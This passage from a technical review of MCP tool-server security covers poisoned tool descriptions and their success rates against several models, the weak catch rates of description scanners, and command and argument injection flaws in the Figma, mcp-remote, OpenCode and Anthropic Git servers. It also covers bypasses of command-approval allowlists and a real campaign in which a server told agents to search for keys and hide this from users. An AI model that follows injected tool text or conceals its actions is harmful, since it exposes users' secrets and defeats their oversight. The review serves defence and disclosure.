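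Shaikh and Montaruli compare that 72.8% with their own maximum of 49.7%, but the two numbers measure different things. Wang and colleagues examined the calls that models wrote but did not run them, which tends to produce higher rates. But they counted only calls to legitimate tools as successes and treated a call to the poisoned tool as a failed attack, whereas half of the successes in the 2026 test were calls to the malicious server's own tools. The attacks and most of the models also differed. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both papers, with a rate of 70.9% in Wang and colleagues' test and 3.6% in the 2026 test. Neither paper explains this gap, which is far too large to attribute to improvements in the model.

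MCPTox is still useful as a record of how models behaved in 2025. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack because they followed instructions better. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.5%. By July 2026 this pattern no longer held for Anthropic's models, which had become more capable and more resistant.

More elaborate attacks can succeed more often than either set of scenarios did. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MCP-ITP, a program that generates poisoned descriptions automatically and reached a success rate of 84.2%. They tested every model on the same 45 scenarios and did not adjust them after a failure, so a persistent attacker might get higher rates than those in the table.

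The benchmark *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, October 2026) tested 25 types of attack on nine models in a single framework. Eight of those models, including Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3, were not in the cross-framework test. The average success rate was 64.4%, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. Many of these attacks do not involve tool descriptions, and some never pass through the model.

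Two of the types resemble the attacks discussed here. Descriptions that demanded an unnecessary extra call succeeded in 51.9% of runs, and descriptions that altered the user's arguments succeeded in 43.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted every attack of the second type, but 40% of the first type succeeded against it. Against Gemini 3.1, 80% of the first type and all of the second succeeded. A model can evidently resist one kind of poisoned description and be vulnerable to another, which is a reason to distrust any single ranking of models.

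Birhan and colleagues also tested code execution, which succeeded in 91.9% of runs. In that attack, tools on the server run system commands, so the rate may depend as much on the server as on the model's decisions. Success rates also varied with the scoring method, averaging 76.7% with fixed rules and 83.3% with a language model as the judge on the same six attacks.

Neither 2026 benchmark includes a model released after July 2026. Eight of the model names in the cross-framework test have no version date, so they may now refer to updated models with different rates.

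### Scanning the descriptions

Since no framework checked the descriptions, Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to test how well such a check would work. It flagged a description if it contained wording typical of instructions, contained encoded text, or was longer than 500 characters. They ran it on their 45 scenarios and on 125 legitimate descriptions from ten public servers.

The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of the 125 honest descriptions. The rule about instructions accounted for all 20 rejections, and the other two rules only added three false alarms. The ten servers averaged about one false alarm each, so users would see a warning almost every time they installed a server. Six of the nine flagged descriptions mentioned another tool on the same server, for instance to indicate which one to use, and a rule that looks for instructions will keep flagging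 honest descriptions like these.

The scanner missed 25 scenarios. Some put the attacker's text in a tool's result, which a scan of descriptions doesn't cover. Others used a different language, phrased the instruction as a policy, or placed it elsewhere in the schema. Kosman had found in 2025 that models would follow instructions placed there. The parameter-binding scenario was also among those missed. None of these texts had been adapted to this scanner, so an attacker who knows its rules should evade it more often.

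Cisco's mcp-scanner performed even worse in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). Using only its built-in text rules, without the optional language model, it caught 15.9% of 731 successful attacks and raised false alarms in 16.3% of 1,140 other sessions, which is no better than chance. The rules matched phrases from published attacks and missed the same instructions in other words. In 52 of the 82 malicious server variants, the harmful change was in the server's code and the tool definitions were identical to those of the benign servers, so no scanner of descriptions could catch them.

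A language model can recognise a paraphrase, but screening tools with one has not solved the problem. Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read each tool's schema before the agent could use it, and then read the tool's results. In all four models they tested, this did not change the success rate of descriptions that demanded an extra call, although each figure comes from only five runs. Language models also raise false alarms. In tests reported in *VIPER-MCP* (2026), Cisco's language-model judge labelled harmless tools as unsafe because it read their descriptions rather than their code and mistook powerful functions for dangerous ones.

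Classifiers trained on examples look more promising. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that these classifiers identified malicious descriptions well, although they had to use the whole text because no single feature was enough. Like every scanner in this group, they can miss a malicious tool that has a clean description.

A framework could also add a warning. Han tested a label telling the model to inspect a tool's code before using it, and not to use the tool if it could not inspect the code. The tool in this experiment fetched an attacker's command and ran it in a shell, so the test is closer to remote code execution than the others. The label cut the share of runs in which the model went along with the attack from 90.6% to 9.4%. When the agent's memory falsely recorded that the user had approved the tool, the share rose to 61.7%. The label also has drawbacks.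 When another tool was available alongside the malicious one, agents treated both as untrustworthy, and a model that followed the label strictly could not use any remote server, because it cannot read the code there.

Some systems show the model fewer tools, which leaves fewer for an attacker to misuse, but the attacker can then target the selection step. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, a language model chose the tools for each task from their descriptions. It selected a poisoned tool in all 39 tasks when the description contained an order to select it, and in none when the wording was softer. A text scanner might well catch such a blunt order, so scanning descriptions could complement limiting the tools shown.

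### Who should check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publishing, and the organisations rejected all five.

- **The maintainers of the MCP development kit** received a report about descriptions that change after approval. They replied that the host should protect users by reviewing tool calls, and that a notification under the attacker's control would not help.
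- **LangChain** received two reports. To the first, about unchecked information from servers, it answered that the library should pass on exactly what the server provides and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The second said that the library silently skips the schema check on arguments for MCP tools. LangChain closed it as intended behaviour.
- **Microsoft** received a report about AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 version in the test. It replied that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes these servers as trusted.
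- **deepset**, the company behind Haystack, also regarded the server as part of a trusted configuration. It expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service, but agreed to make its documentation clearer.

The researchers conclude that no layer takes responsibility and call this a "structural accountability vacuum". The replies don't fully support this. The MCP maintainers assign the task to the host, and Microsoft and deepset assign it to whoever installs the server. Only LangChain's reply names nobody, though the researchers take it to mean the model providers. The evidence is also narrow, because the reports concerned only two of the tested frameworks, LangChain and Haystack, and none went to a model provider about its model. A weaker claim is better supported, that each organisation leaves the checking to someone poorly equipped to do it.

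The MCP maintainers are right that a malicious server would not announce its own changes, but reviewing tool calls is a weak substitute when the host does not show them properly. In Invariant Labs' demonstrations, Cursor's dialog hid the stolen data. LangChain's response to the first report is reasonable, because the scanner results suggest that a library that judged descriptions would regularly interrupt honest users and still miss most attacks. That reasoning does not apply to the second report, because checking arguments against a schema is an exact test. The protocol already requires servers to do this check, so repeating it in the library would mainly help with careless servers.

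Microsoft and deepset's argument is sound for malicious local servers, which can do harm without a poisoned description, but weaker for remote servers. deepset's comparison with outside services is also incomplete, because an ordinary service returns data to a program without telling the program how to use its other services. Microsoft took the risk more seriously in its June 2026 security guidance than in its reply about AutoGen. It recommended that companies keep a list of approved publishers, name an owner for every outside server and check tool descriptions for commands, in part with Microsoft's own products. In the guidance's finance example, the description changed after the company had approved the server, so vetting at installation would not have caught the change.

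A real campaign followed the same pattern in August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server with two harmless-looking text tools that behaved normally for the first three calls. After that, the server gave the agent new instructions to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user. Within 74 minutes, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to other people's projects, most of which would have added the server to the project's configuration. None had been accepted through GitHub's normal process when Fogel reviewed them. A developer who vetted the server with one or two trial calls, as deepset's advice might lead them to do, would have found nothing wrong.

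Like Invariant Labs, Fogel recommends comparing each tool definition with a stored fingerprint. A framework could do this without deciding whether any text is malicious, so LangChain's objection to validation would not apply.

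## The Figma server and tool arguments pasted into shell commands

Comparing tool definitions with a stored fingerprint helps against servers that turn malicious, but not against flaws in a legitimate server's own code, such as the one in the Framelink Figma MCP Server in 2025. This open-source server lets coding agents such as Cursor read layouts and images from Figma, a design application. It was released in February 2025 and had about 600,000 downloads by the time Imperva, a security company, published *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server*. The report explains how an outsider could use the flaw, CVE-2025-53967, to run commands on a developer's computer through the server.

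### A second way to send a web request

The server answers a tool call by requesting data from Figma over the web. Some company networks block such requests, so version 0.4.0 added a fallback, according to the change log on the *figma-developer-mcp* page of Glama's MCP server directory. When the first request failed, the server tried again with curl, a command-line program for web requests.

The server ran curl through a shell. It combined the program's name, some options, the request's headers (extra information such as an access token) and the web address into one line of text, which the shell read as a command. Part of the address came straight from the tool call, where the model supplies the key that identifies a Figma file.

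A log in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-gxw4-4fc5-9gr5* (2025) shows that the server also fell back to curl after an ordinary "not found" reply from Figma, so the flaw was not limited to unusual company networks. In *CVE-2025-53967 Detail* (2025), the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classifies the flaw as an "unprotected alternate channel", which fits because the ordinary request never involved a shell.

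### How a file name breaks a command

The same mistake is easy to make in `file_history`, the invented tool that shows recent changes to a file. Suppose its server builds the Git command by adding the path to the end of a piece of text. (The two dashes tell Git that only file names follow.)

```
"git log -5 -- " + path
```

This works for `notes/plan.txt`. If the file is called `meeting notes.txt`, the shell receives this line:

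```
git log -5 -- meeting notes.txt
```

The shell splits a command at its spaces, so Git receives two file names, `meeting` and `notes.txt`. Neither file exists, so the developer sees an empty history.

The server's author might respond by putting quotation marks around the path, which tell the shell to keep everything between them together. That solves the problem with the space, but it fails for a file called `Anna's notes.txt`:

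```
git log -5 -- 'Anna's notes.txt'
```

The shell reads the apostrophe in the name as the closing quotation mark. This leaves the rest of the name outside the quotation, and the final mark opens a new quotation that never closes. The shell reports an error and Git does not start.

Both commands fail because the shell receives a single line of text, with no record of which characters the server's author wrote and which came from the file name, so it parses them all by the same rules. A stray space or apostrophe only breaks the command, but an attacker who can choose the value can include characters that start another command. The Figma server put the address in double quotation marks, but the shell still interprets some special characters inside them.

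### Giving the program a list

The safe form does without the shell. The server asks the operating system to start Git and hands over the arguments as a list:

```
program:    git
arguments:  ["log", "-5", "--", "Anna's notes.txt"]
```

The list already separates the arguments, so no program has to look for spaces or quotation marks to find where each one ends. Git receives the whole file name, including the apostrophe, as one value.

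Node.js, which runs the Figma server's JavaScript code, can start a program with `exec`, which passes a line of text to a shell, or `execFile`, which takes a program and a list of arguments. Version 0.6.3 of the Figma server uses `execFile`. The repaired code, in Glama's *fetch-with-retry.ts*, passes curl's options, each header and the address as separate arguments.

A program that receives a value in an argument list can still misread it as an option, which was a problem in Anthropic's own Git server, or use it to open a file outside the intended folder. The repaired Figma server is fairly safe from the first problem because its requests begin with Figma's web address, which curl does not mistake for an option.

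The alternative is to keep the shell and escape the value, which means adding marks that tell the shell to treat special characters as ordinary ones. This can work if the programmer gets every detail right, but the rules differ between shells and depend on whether the value is inside quotation marks. The programmer also has to escape every value in the command, because missing one is enough to allow an attack. The Figma server's command contained both the address and a header with the access token.

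Rejecting special characters is simpler but blocks legitimate input. Anna's file has an apostrophe in its name, and many web addresses contain an ampersand, which has a special meaning in most shells. Validation is useful when only a narrow set of values is allowed, as with a Figma file key, and version 0.6.3 added it alongside the argument list. If the check misses something, the value still does not reach a shell.

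### From the local network or through the agent

Version 0.6.3 also limited the server's web interface to connections from the same computer. Before that, running the server with this interface exposed it on every network the computer was connected to, because the code did not specify an address to listen on. The interface also required no password. Each client received a session number, but Imperva stresses that this was not a form of authentication.

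Someone on the same public Wi-Fi could therefore send a tool call without involving a model. Imperva adds that a website the developer visited could do the same through DNS rebinding, in which the site's name starts pointing to the visitor's own computer after the page has loaded. When a client ran the server locally over standard input and output, an attacker could not connect to it and needed a prompt injection to get the harmful value into a tool call.

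These different routes probably explain why the severity scores for the flaw differ. GitHub Advisory Database describes an attack through prompt injection and gives the flaw 7.5 out of 10, assuming the attack is difficult and needs some action by the user. Zero Day Initiative's *Framelink Figma MCP Server fetchWithRetry Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) assumes neither and gives it 9.8. That advisory has its own CVE number, CVE-2025-15061, but it concerns the same function and refers to the same fix. Its researchers reported the problem on 7 October 2025, eight days after version 0.6.3 came out, so this appears to be a second number for the same flaw.

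Imperva first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2025 and sent a full report on 16 July. On 22 July, a public pull request (a proposed change to the code) revealed how the flaw worked. The maintainers merged a partial fix on 13 August and released the complete one on 29 September, almost ten weeks after the details became public.

### Three more servers

In July 2025, *CVE-2025-54073* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported the same fault in mcp-package-docs, a server that looks up documentation for software packages. The server also passed unchecked input to `exec`, and the description of the flaw is almost identical to the one GitHub later published for the Figma server. Version 0.1.27 contains the fix, though the entry recommends 0.1.28.

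The next flaw, CVE-2025-54994, was in create-mcp-server-stdio, a template that developers use as a starting point for their own servers. The template includes a sample tool that finds which program is using a given network port. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and recommends using `execFile` with `--`, which marks the end of a program's options. The template's maintainer fixed the flaw in version 0.0.13.

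The score looks too high for the code that the advisory quotes. The sample tool declares the port as a number, and a server that enforces this type will reject text before it reaches the shell. The advisory does not discuss this. The code is still fragile because it pastes the output of one command into another. If two programs are using the port, the first command prints two numbers on separate lines, and the shell reads the second line as a new command. That only makes the tool fail, but a developer who adapts the sample for a parameter that accepts text will create a real vulnerability. Updating the template also does not fix existing servers built from it.

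The third project, awesome-cursor-mpc-server, offers a code-review tool for Cursor. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7629* (2026), versions up to 2.0.1 allow command injection, and somebody has published a working attack. When the record appeared on 2 May 2026, the maintainer had not responded to a pull request about the problem. OpenCVE still listed no fix in August.

The flaw is most likely still there, and the maintainer may never release a fix. The project's description in Glama's *AI Development Assistant MCP Server* still called it a tutorial demo in November 2026 and said that its author "likely won't be fixing issues". SourcePulse's *awesome-cursor-mpc-server*, a page that tracks activity on the project, showed in April that the code had last changed about a year earlier.

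Users can apply the proposed change themselves or remove the tool, as SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7629* suggests. That page, which the security company generated with AI, also describes attacks over the network. But under the project's instructions, Cursor starts the server locally and communicates with it over standard input and output, so an attacker would normally have to go through the agent.

Two of these four projects are meant for other developers to learn from or copy, which may be one reason the same fault recurs. Measuring how common the fault is would take systematic testing rather than four cases, because researchers choose which servers to examine and rarely publish anything about those without it.

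### When the server supplies the value

In those four projects, a client sends the harmful value to a server. A server can also send one to a client, as in CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the mcp-remote package. The package lets applications that support only local servers, as Claude Desktop once did, communicate with remote ones.

Many remote servers require users to sign in through OAuth, a common standard for granting one program access to another service. The client asks the server for the address of its sign-in page and opens it in the user's browser. mcp-remote opened the address with a JavaScript package called `open`, which on Windows put the address into a shell command and ran it in PowerShell. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) demonstrated that a malicious server could reply with an address that made PowerShell run any command the attacker wanted.

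On macOS and Linux, `open` did not use a shell. JFrog's researchers could still start programs there, but with little control over the arguments. They thought further research might lead to full control.

This happened while mcp-remote was setting up the connection, before the model had called a tool. The user did not have to approve anything, because mcp-remote contacted the server as soon as Claude Desktop started. A legitimate server could also be dangerous if the user connected to it without encryption, since someone on the local network could replace its reply.

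Before mcp-remote opened an address, a standard function converted the spaces in it into codes. The function was designed to produce valid web addresses, not to protect a shell, but it nearly stopped the researchers from running commands with arguments of their choice. They eventually found a kind of address that the function left unchanged.

The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16. JFrog, which published its report on 9 July 2025, also advises users to connect only to servers they trust and only over encrypted connections.

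Other clients had similar problems. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-35147* (2025) describes one in openmcp-client, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, that affects versions before 0.1.12 on Windows. In September 2025, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* reported that malicious servers could run code through Anthropic's and Google's coding agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and attributed this to missing checks during sign-in. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* notes that the standard libraries of many programming languages include a generally safe way to open a browser, and warns about third-party packages that do the same job.

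### OpenCode's unannounced fix

On 19 October 2026, 15 months after JFrog's report, Pillar Security disclosed almost the same flaw in OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent. The cause was again the `open` package. Someone had reported its behaviour on Windows as a risk in 2023, and version 11 fixed it, but OpenCode had stayed on an older version, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026).

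The flaw affected OpenCode 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows, including the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. The attack worked only if a developer started the sign-in, so having the server in the configuration was not enough. Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8, which seems high for an attack that depends on this step.

Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, released the fix in version 1.18.33 on 28 September. The fix added a check that the address is an ordinary web address and updated `open`. The check alone would not have stopped the attack, because a valid HTTPS address can contain characters that PowerShell treats as a command. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Pillar considers the update the crucial part, because the newer `open` quotes the address correctly for PowerShell.

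The fix therefore relies on escaping, but a shared package does the escaping, so its maintainers can correct mistakes for everyone who updates. Pillar recommends keeping untrusted addresses out of shell commands and passing them as arguments instead. This works only if the program that receives them is not a shell. If a client starts PowerShell with a list of arguments and one of them is a command containing the address, the original problem remains.

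Pillar's main complaint was that Anomaly told nobody about the flaw. Anomaly fixed it within a month of receiving Pillar's private report on 29 August, but described the change as a reorganisation of the code that opens the browser. Neither that description nor the release notes mentioned security. Anomaly also did not request a CVE number or publish an advisory. Organisations usually find vulnerable software by comparing their installed versions with lists of known flaws, and this flaw was not on those lists.

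When Pillar asked for a CVE, Anomaly answered that malicious MCP servers fall outside its threat model. Its security policy describes user-configured servers as "outside our trust boundary". Microsoft gave a similar answer about AutoGen. The argument is again weak for remote servers, because a developer who adds one agrees only to exchange messages with it. A trustworthy server can also come under someone else's control later, for example when its domain name changes owner.

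Anomaly had published advisories for other code-execution flaws in OpenCode that year, so it does not object to advisories in general. Nothing indicates that it kept quiet to avoid alerting attackers, which would be a poor reason for an open-source program because attackers can read the changed code and work out what it repairs. Most users will not read the code, and for three weeks they had no particular reason to install the update. Even after Pillar's disclosure, users have to check their version of OpenCode by hand. The Hacker News advises those who cannot upgrade yet to remove any remote servers they have not vetted.

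## Anthropic's Git server and arguments read as options or paths

Anthropic's own Git server, mcp-server-git, passed values to Git as separate arguments, so no shell interpreted them. This avoided the fault behind the Figma and OpenCode flaws, but the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in the server on 20 January 2026. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains how a prompt injection, for example in a project's README file, could make an agent read or overwrite files through the server. If the agent also had a tool for writing files, the attacker could run code.

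The server lets agents read a project's history, compare versions and record changes. It is one of several reference servers that show developers how to build their own. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026), Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, called it "the one developers are expected to copy". Developers may well copy it even though its package page, Anthropic's *mcp-server-git 2026.1.14* (2026), labels it a beta version "in early development".

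### A file name that begins with a hyphen

Suppose a weather project keeps one file of notes for each temperature, and the file for three degrees below zero has the name `-3`. A developer asks for its history. The server behind `file_history` starts Git without a shell, but its author has forgotten the two dashes that announce file names:

```
program:    git
arguments:  ["log", "-5", "-3"]
```

Git receives `-3` intact, as a separate argument. But Git recognises options by their leading hyphen, and `-3` is a valid option that limits the output to three changes. Since no file name remains, Git prints the last three changes to the whole project. It reports no error, so the model will probably present them as the file's history.

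This is argument injection, here by accident, and starting Git without a shell did not prevent it. Restoring the dashes solves the problem for file names:

```
arguments:  ["log", "-5", "--", "-3"]
```

Git now shows up to five changes to the right file.

### Three unchecked values

CVE-2025-68144 was an argument injection of this kind. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025), an entry in the public list of CVEs, two of the server's tools passed a value from the model to Git without checking it. The value was supposed to be a reference, a name for a version of the project, such as a branch. Git has an option that writes its output to a file, so an attacker could pass that option instead of a reference and overwrite any file the server could change. Cyata notes that the output was usually empty, so overwriting a file usually erased its contents.

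Adding `--` before the value would not have worked here. Git would have looked for a file with the name of the branch.

When users started the server, they could choose a setting meant to restrict it to one repository (a project folder that Git manages). Under CVE-2025-68145, the server did not check the repository path in each tool call against that setting. MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) states that calls could therefore reach any other repository the server had access to.

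The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-68143, extended this to ordinary folders. The server's `git_init` tool, which created repositories, accepted any location (MITRE, *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations*, 2025). The server's other tools only worked in existing repositories, but an agent could turn a folder of private files into one and then read the files into the model's context. The attacker would have needed another tool to send the contents out.

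### Why writing files was enough to run code

In Cyata's demonstration, the Git server could not run the attacker's code without a second tool that wrote files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem server or a code editor's built-in editing tool. Neither the Git server, which offered a fixed set of Git operations, nor the file-writing tool, which only saved text, looks like a way to run programs. The file-writing tools also could not mark files as executable, which macOS and Linux normally require before running a file as a program.

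Git's configuration connected them. Each repository has its own configuration file, and some settings in it name programs for Git to start during ordinary operations, for example to speed up work in large projects. An agent with both tools could therefore change which program Git would start, and then use Git to start it. The missing permission made no difference because Git itself ran the configured command, so write access to this file in effect let the agent run commands as the user.

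The file-writing tool could do this within its own limits, since the repository could be in a folder where it was allowed to write. Someone reviewing either tool alone could easily have missed the problem.

Cyata says the flaws "work on any configuration out of the box". This is true of reading and overwriting files, but code execution also required a second tool. Cyata believes most setups had one at the time, and adds that some of these tools have since become more restricted.

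Git's configuration was already known to be dangerous. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) warned that, on a computer with several users, one user could place a configuration file where another user's Git would read it and run commands from it. The problem has returned with AI agents. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that let the configuration in a received project run commands in seven coding agents. Four of the flaws were still unpatched. The attacks didn't need a file-writing tool, because whoever sent the project had already written the configuration.

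### Four fixes, and two further flaws

The CVE records give these scores and fixed versions, including those for a related flaw from 2026:

| Flaw | What the server failed to check | Fixed in | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where it created a repository | 2025.9.25 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether Git would read a value as an option | 2025.12.17 | 6.3 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether a repository was inside the allowed folder | 2025.12.17 | 6.4 |
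| CVE-2026-27735 | Whether a file to be added was inside the repository | 2026.1.14 | 6.4 |

Anthropic removed the `git_init` tool on the grounds that the server was only meant for existing repositories. This is the most reliable of the fixes because it leaves no check that could fail. But Git still follows the configuration of existing repositories, so running the server alongside a file-writing tool can still be unsafe. Cyata still recommends that users check which servers they run together.

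The server now refuses references that begin with a hyphen, since they look like options. This hardly affects users, because Git does not let them create branches with such names. Applying the same rule to file names would stop the weather project from using its own notes, so `--` is the better solution there.

The hyphen rule excludes one known kind of bad value. The server also looks up the reference in the repository before using it, and accepts only names that Git can match to a real version. This lookup can itself be vulnerable if it runs a Git command with the unchecked value. Git's manual therefore recommends using an end-of-options marker when a program verifies a name from an untrusted source. In mcp-server-git, the hyphen rule protects the lookup instead.

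To enforce the folder limit, the server follows any links in the configured and requested paths to find where each one leads. It then checks that the requested location is inside the allowed one before running any Git operation.

This comparison is easy to get wrong, and Anthropic's Filesystem server had done so a few months earlier. Beber's *EscapeRoute*, a report from the security company Cymulate, describes how that server only checked whether the requested path began with the characters of the allowed path. If the allowed folder is `/work/plan`, its neighbour `/work/plan-old` passes this test, so a server has to compare the paths folder by folder.

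The Filesystem server had a second fault in its handling of links. It raised an error when a link led outside the allowed folder, but the error-handling code assumed that the file did not exist yet and approved the request after checking only the folder containing the link. Beber used this to write a file that macOS acts on when the user logs in, and so ran code without Git. In one test, the Claude model's response described its access to a folder outside its permitted list as a possible "security vulnerability", but the server had already carried out the call.

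Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, whose author found the flaw independently, calls it a classic type of vulnerability and comments that file system security is hard to get right. The later history of the Git server supports this. Its December fix checked the repository's path, but not the separate list of file paths passed to the tool for adding files. MITRE's *mcp-server-git* (2026) reports that these paths could lead outside the repository, so an agent could add private files to the project's history. The tool added files through a Python library instead of Git's command line, which avoided the risk of argument injection, but the library lacked a boundary check that Git's own program makes. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), the agent could then have exposed the private files by uploading the project.

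In *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out*, rulestack (2026) reports another gap in the folder limit, which lasted until version 2026.10.28. A folder can contain a small file that redirects Git to repository data stored elsewhere. A path can therefore be inside the allowed folder, with no ordinary link, while Git works on data outside it. A check based only on the file system's rules cannot detect this, because Git itself does the redirection.

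### An order of checks for any tool argument

The fixes suggest an order in which the author of a server can deal with each argument:

1. **Remove what the tool does not need.** A server that works in only one repository can take its path from the user's settings, and the model then has no path to supply.
2. **Check the type and form against the schema.** This is cheap and catches most honest mistakes.
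3. **Resolve paths and compare them with the allowed folder.** This has to come before any check that uses the repository, since otherwise the server has already opened something outside the limit.
4. **Make sure the program cannot read the value as an option.** Depending on the program and the kind of value, the server can reject a leading hyphen or put a marker before the value.
5. **Confirm that a name refers to something that exists.** It also has to be the right kind of thing, such as a branch where the tool expects a version.
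6. **Pass on the value that was checked, as a separate argument and without a shell.** If the server checks a resolved path but then gives Git the original text, the two may no longer lead to the same place.

Every parameter needs this treatment, including each item in a list. The flaw in the tool for adding files arose because a check on one path did not cover the others.

Not every tool needs all six steps. An argument that must be a number between 1 and 50, for example, needs only the first two. But a value can pass all six and still be harmful, because each check covers only one call. Text that an agent saves to an allowed file may be valid for the file-writing tool and become dangerous only when Git reads it.

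### Six months from report to fix

Cyata's first report to Anthropic, sent on 24 June 2025, described the missing folder check and the way `git_init` exposed private files. Anthropic closed it the next day as "informative", a label for reports that do not call for action. Cyata kept looking and sent a second report on 6 July, covering the argument injection and the code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

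The version without `git_init` came out on 25 September. The other two fixes followed on 17 December, almost six months after Cyata's first report. Anthropic had known about a similar weakness in its Filesystem server since Beber's report of 30 March 2025, and released a fix on 1 July, a week after Cyata's first report on the Git server. It is hard to see why Anthropic treated a broken folder limit as a vulnerability in one server and as merely informative in the other. Cyata gives no reason for the initial decision.

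Arghire, in *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*, dates all three fixes to December, but according to the CVE record, `git_init` was removed in September. The records for the other two flaws name version 2025.12.17 as the fix, though it had not been released when they were written. The release list in piwheels' *mcp-server-git* includes 2025.12.18 but not 2025.12.17, so the fixes evidently came out a day later than planned. Users now need at least 2026.10.28 anyway because of the gap in the folder limit.

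The severity scores differ by version of the CVSS scoring system. The Hacker News lists scores from 7.1 to 8.8 under version 3 and from 6.3 to 6.5 under version 4, which the CVE records use. Version 4 separates harm to the vulnerable program from harm to other systems. The Git server's records list all the harm under other systems, which lowers the score.

That is a matter of judgement, as a similar flaw in an unrelated project shows. Lutra Security's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026) describes how the Git server by the developer cyanheads also let Git read references as options and overwrite files. This flaw has a score of 8.7, compared with 6.3 for Anthropic's server, under the same version of CVSS. The higher score counts the overwritten files as harm to the server itself and is based on the assumption that the user does not have to do anything, so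 the scores are a poor guide to which server was more dangerous.

TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* found no reports of attacks that used Anthropic's server.

### "Safe" commands that run without approval

Argument injection also affects agents that run commands directly. Many coding agents ask the user before running a command but, to spare users dozens of confirmations, make an exception for a list of supposedly harmless programs, such as those that search files or show a project's history. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) shows that an attacker can use such a list to bypass confirmation.

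The researchers ran code of their choice in three popular agents, which they did not name because the makers were still working on fixes. Each attack needed only one prompt. Most such systems start commands without a shell, so an attacker cannot simply add a second command. But many check only the program's name against the list of approved programs, not its arguments. Git and several search tools have options that write files or start other programs, so approving these tools by name also allows those options.

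The three agents had different designs:

- One had a broad list that included running a project's tests, and an option of the test program let the researchers choose another program to run.
- Another had a short list and a filter for options known to be dangerous. The researchers found two programs that the filter did not cover. One could write a file and the other could run it.
- The third did not let the model write commands at all. It offered a dedicated tool for searching files, but the tool's code added the search term to the argument list without a marker, so the program could read it as an option.

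The agent with the filter failed for much the same reason as the Git server with a file-writing tool. Two permissions that looked harmless separately allowed code execution when combined. The agent's makers had tried to check the arguments, so its failure is more telling than that of the broad list. Common programs have hundreds of options between them, and a filter fails if it misses one dangerous option. Trail of Bits calls lists of safe commands "fundamentally flawed" unless a sandbox limits what the commands can do.

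Its main recommendation is therefore a sandbox. Where that is not possible, it recommends dedicated tools over lists of commands, because a tool's code gives developers one place to check the input. These tools should start programs without a shell and put `--` before any value from the model. That would have protected the search tool, though `--` does not work for every kind of value, such as the Git server's references. Developers who still keep a list should make it much shorter and regularly compare it with public catalogues of programs that attackers can misuse.

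Trail of Bits also advises developers to log every command and to ask the user again when a series of calls looks suspicious. Logging helps investigators after an attack but does not prevent one. Asking again could catch combinations of calls that checks on individual arguments would miss, if developers can define "suspicious" narrowly enough that users don't go back to approving everything.

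## Automated testing of 273 tool servers

Researchers found the flaws in the Figma and Git servers by examining one project at a time. In October 2026, *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues) reported an automated test of 273 open-source MCP servers. The test found 253 reproducible bugs in 118 of the servers, but only three of the bugs were command injections.

The study's premise is that a tool call can fit the schema and still be malicious. In six frameworks, the researchers got a model to emit tool calls chosen by an outsider. They conclude that a server should distrust every argument and that its code has to enforce what the tool's description states.

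### Testing a tool against its own description

The researchers' program, ToFu, is a fuzzer, a program that runs software many times with generated inputs and watches for failures. Most fuzzers look for crashes, so they would miss the fault in the paper's main example. According to its description, a file tool opens files within the workspace, the folder the agent is working in. When a faulty version receives a path outside the workspace, it opens the file and returns the contents as usual. Nothing crashes, and the path is a valid string. A tester can recognise the fault only by knowing that the tool should stay within the workspace, and only the description contains that information.

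ToFu therefore starts from the text that the model sees:

1. It reads the tool's name, description and input schema.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, matches the arguments to checks from a fixed set of 74. A path calls for a check that it stays in the folder, and a web address calls for a check that it does not lead into a private network. GPT-4.1 also decides whether the tool should reject a bad value, return something harmless such as an empty list, or accept it.
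3. GPT-4.1 writes about 11 starting inputs, and the fuzzer produces variations that fit the schema, so that they get past the first validation.
4. ToFu runs the tool with these inputs for 60 seconds, at roughly 43 calls per second.
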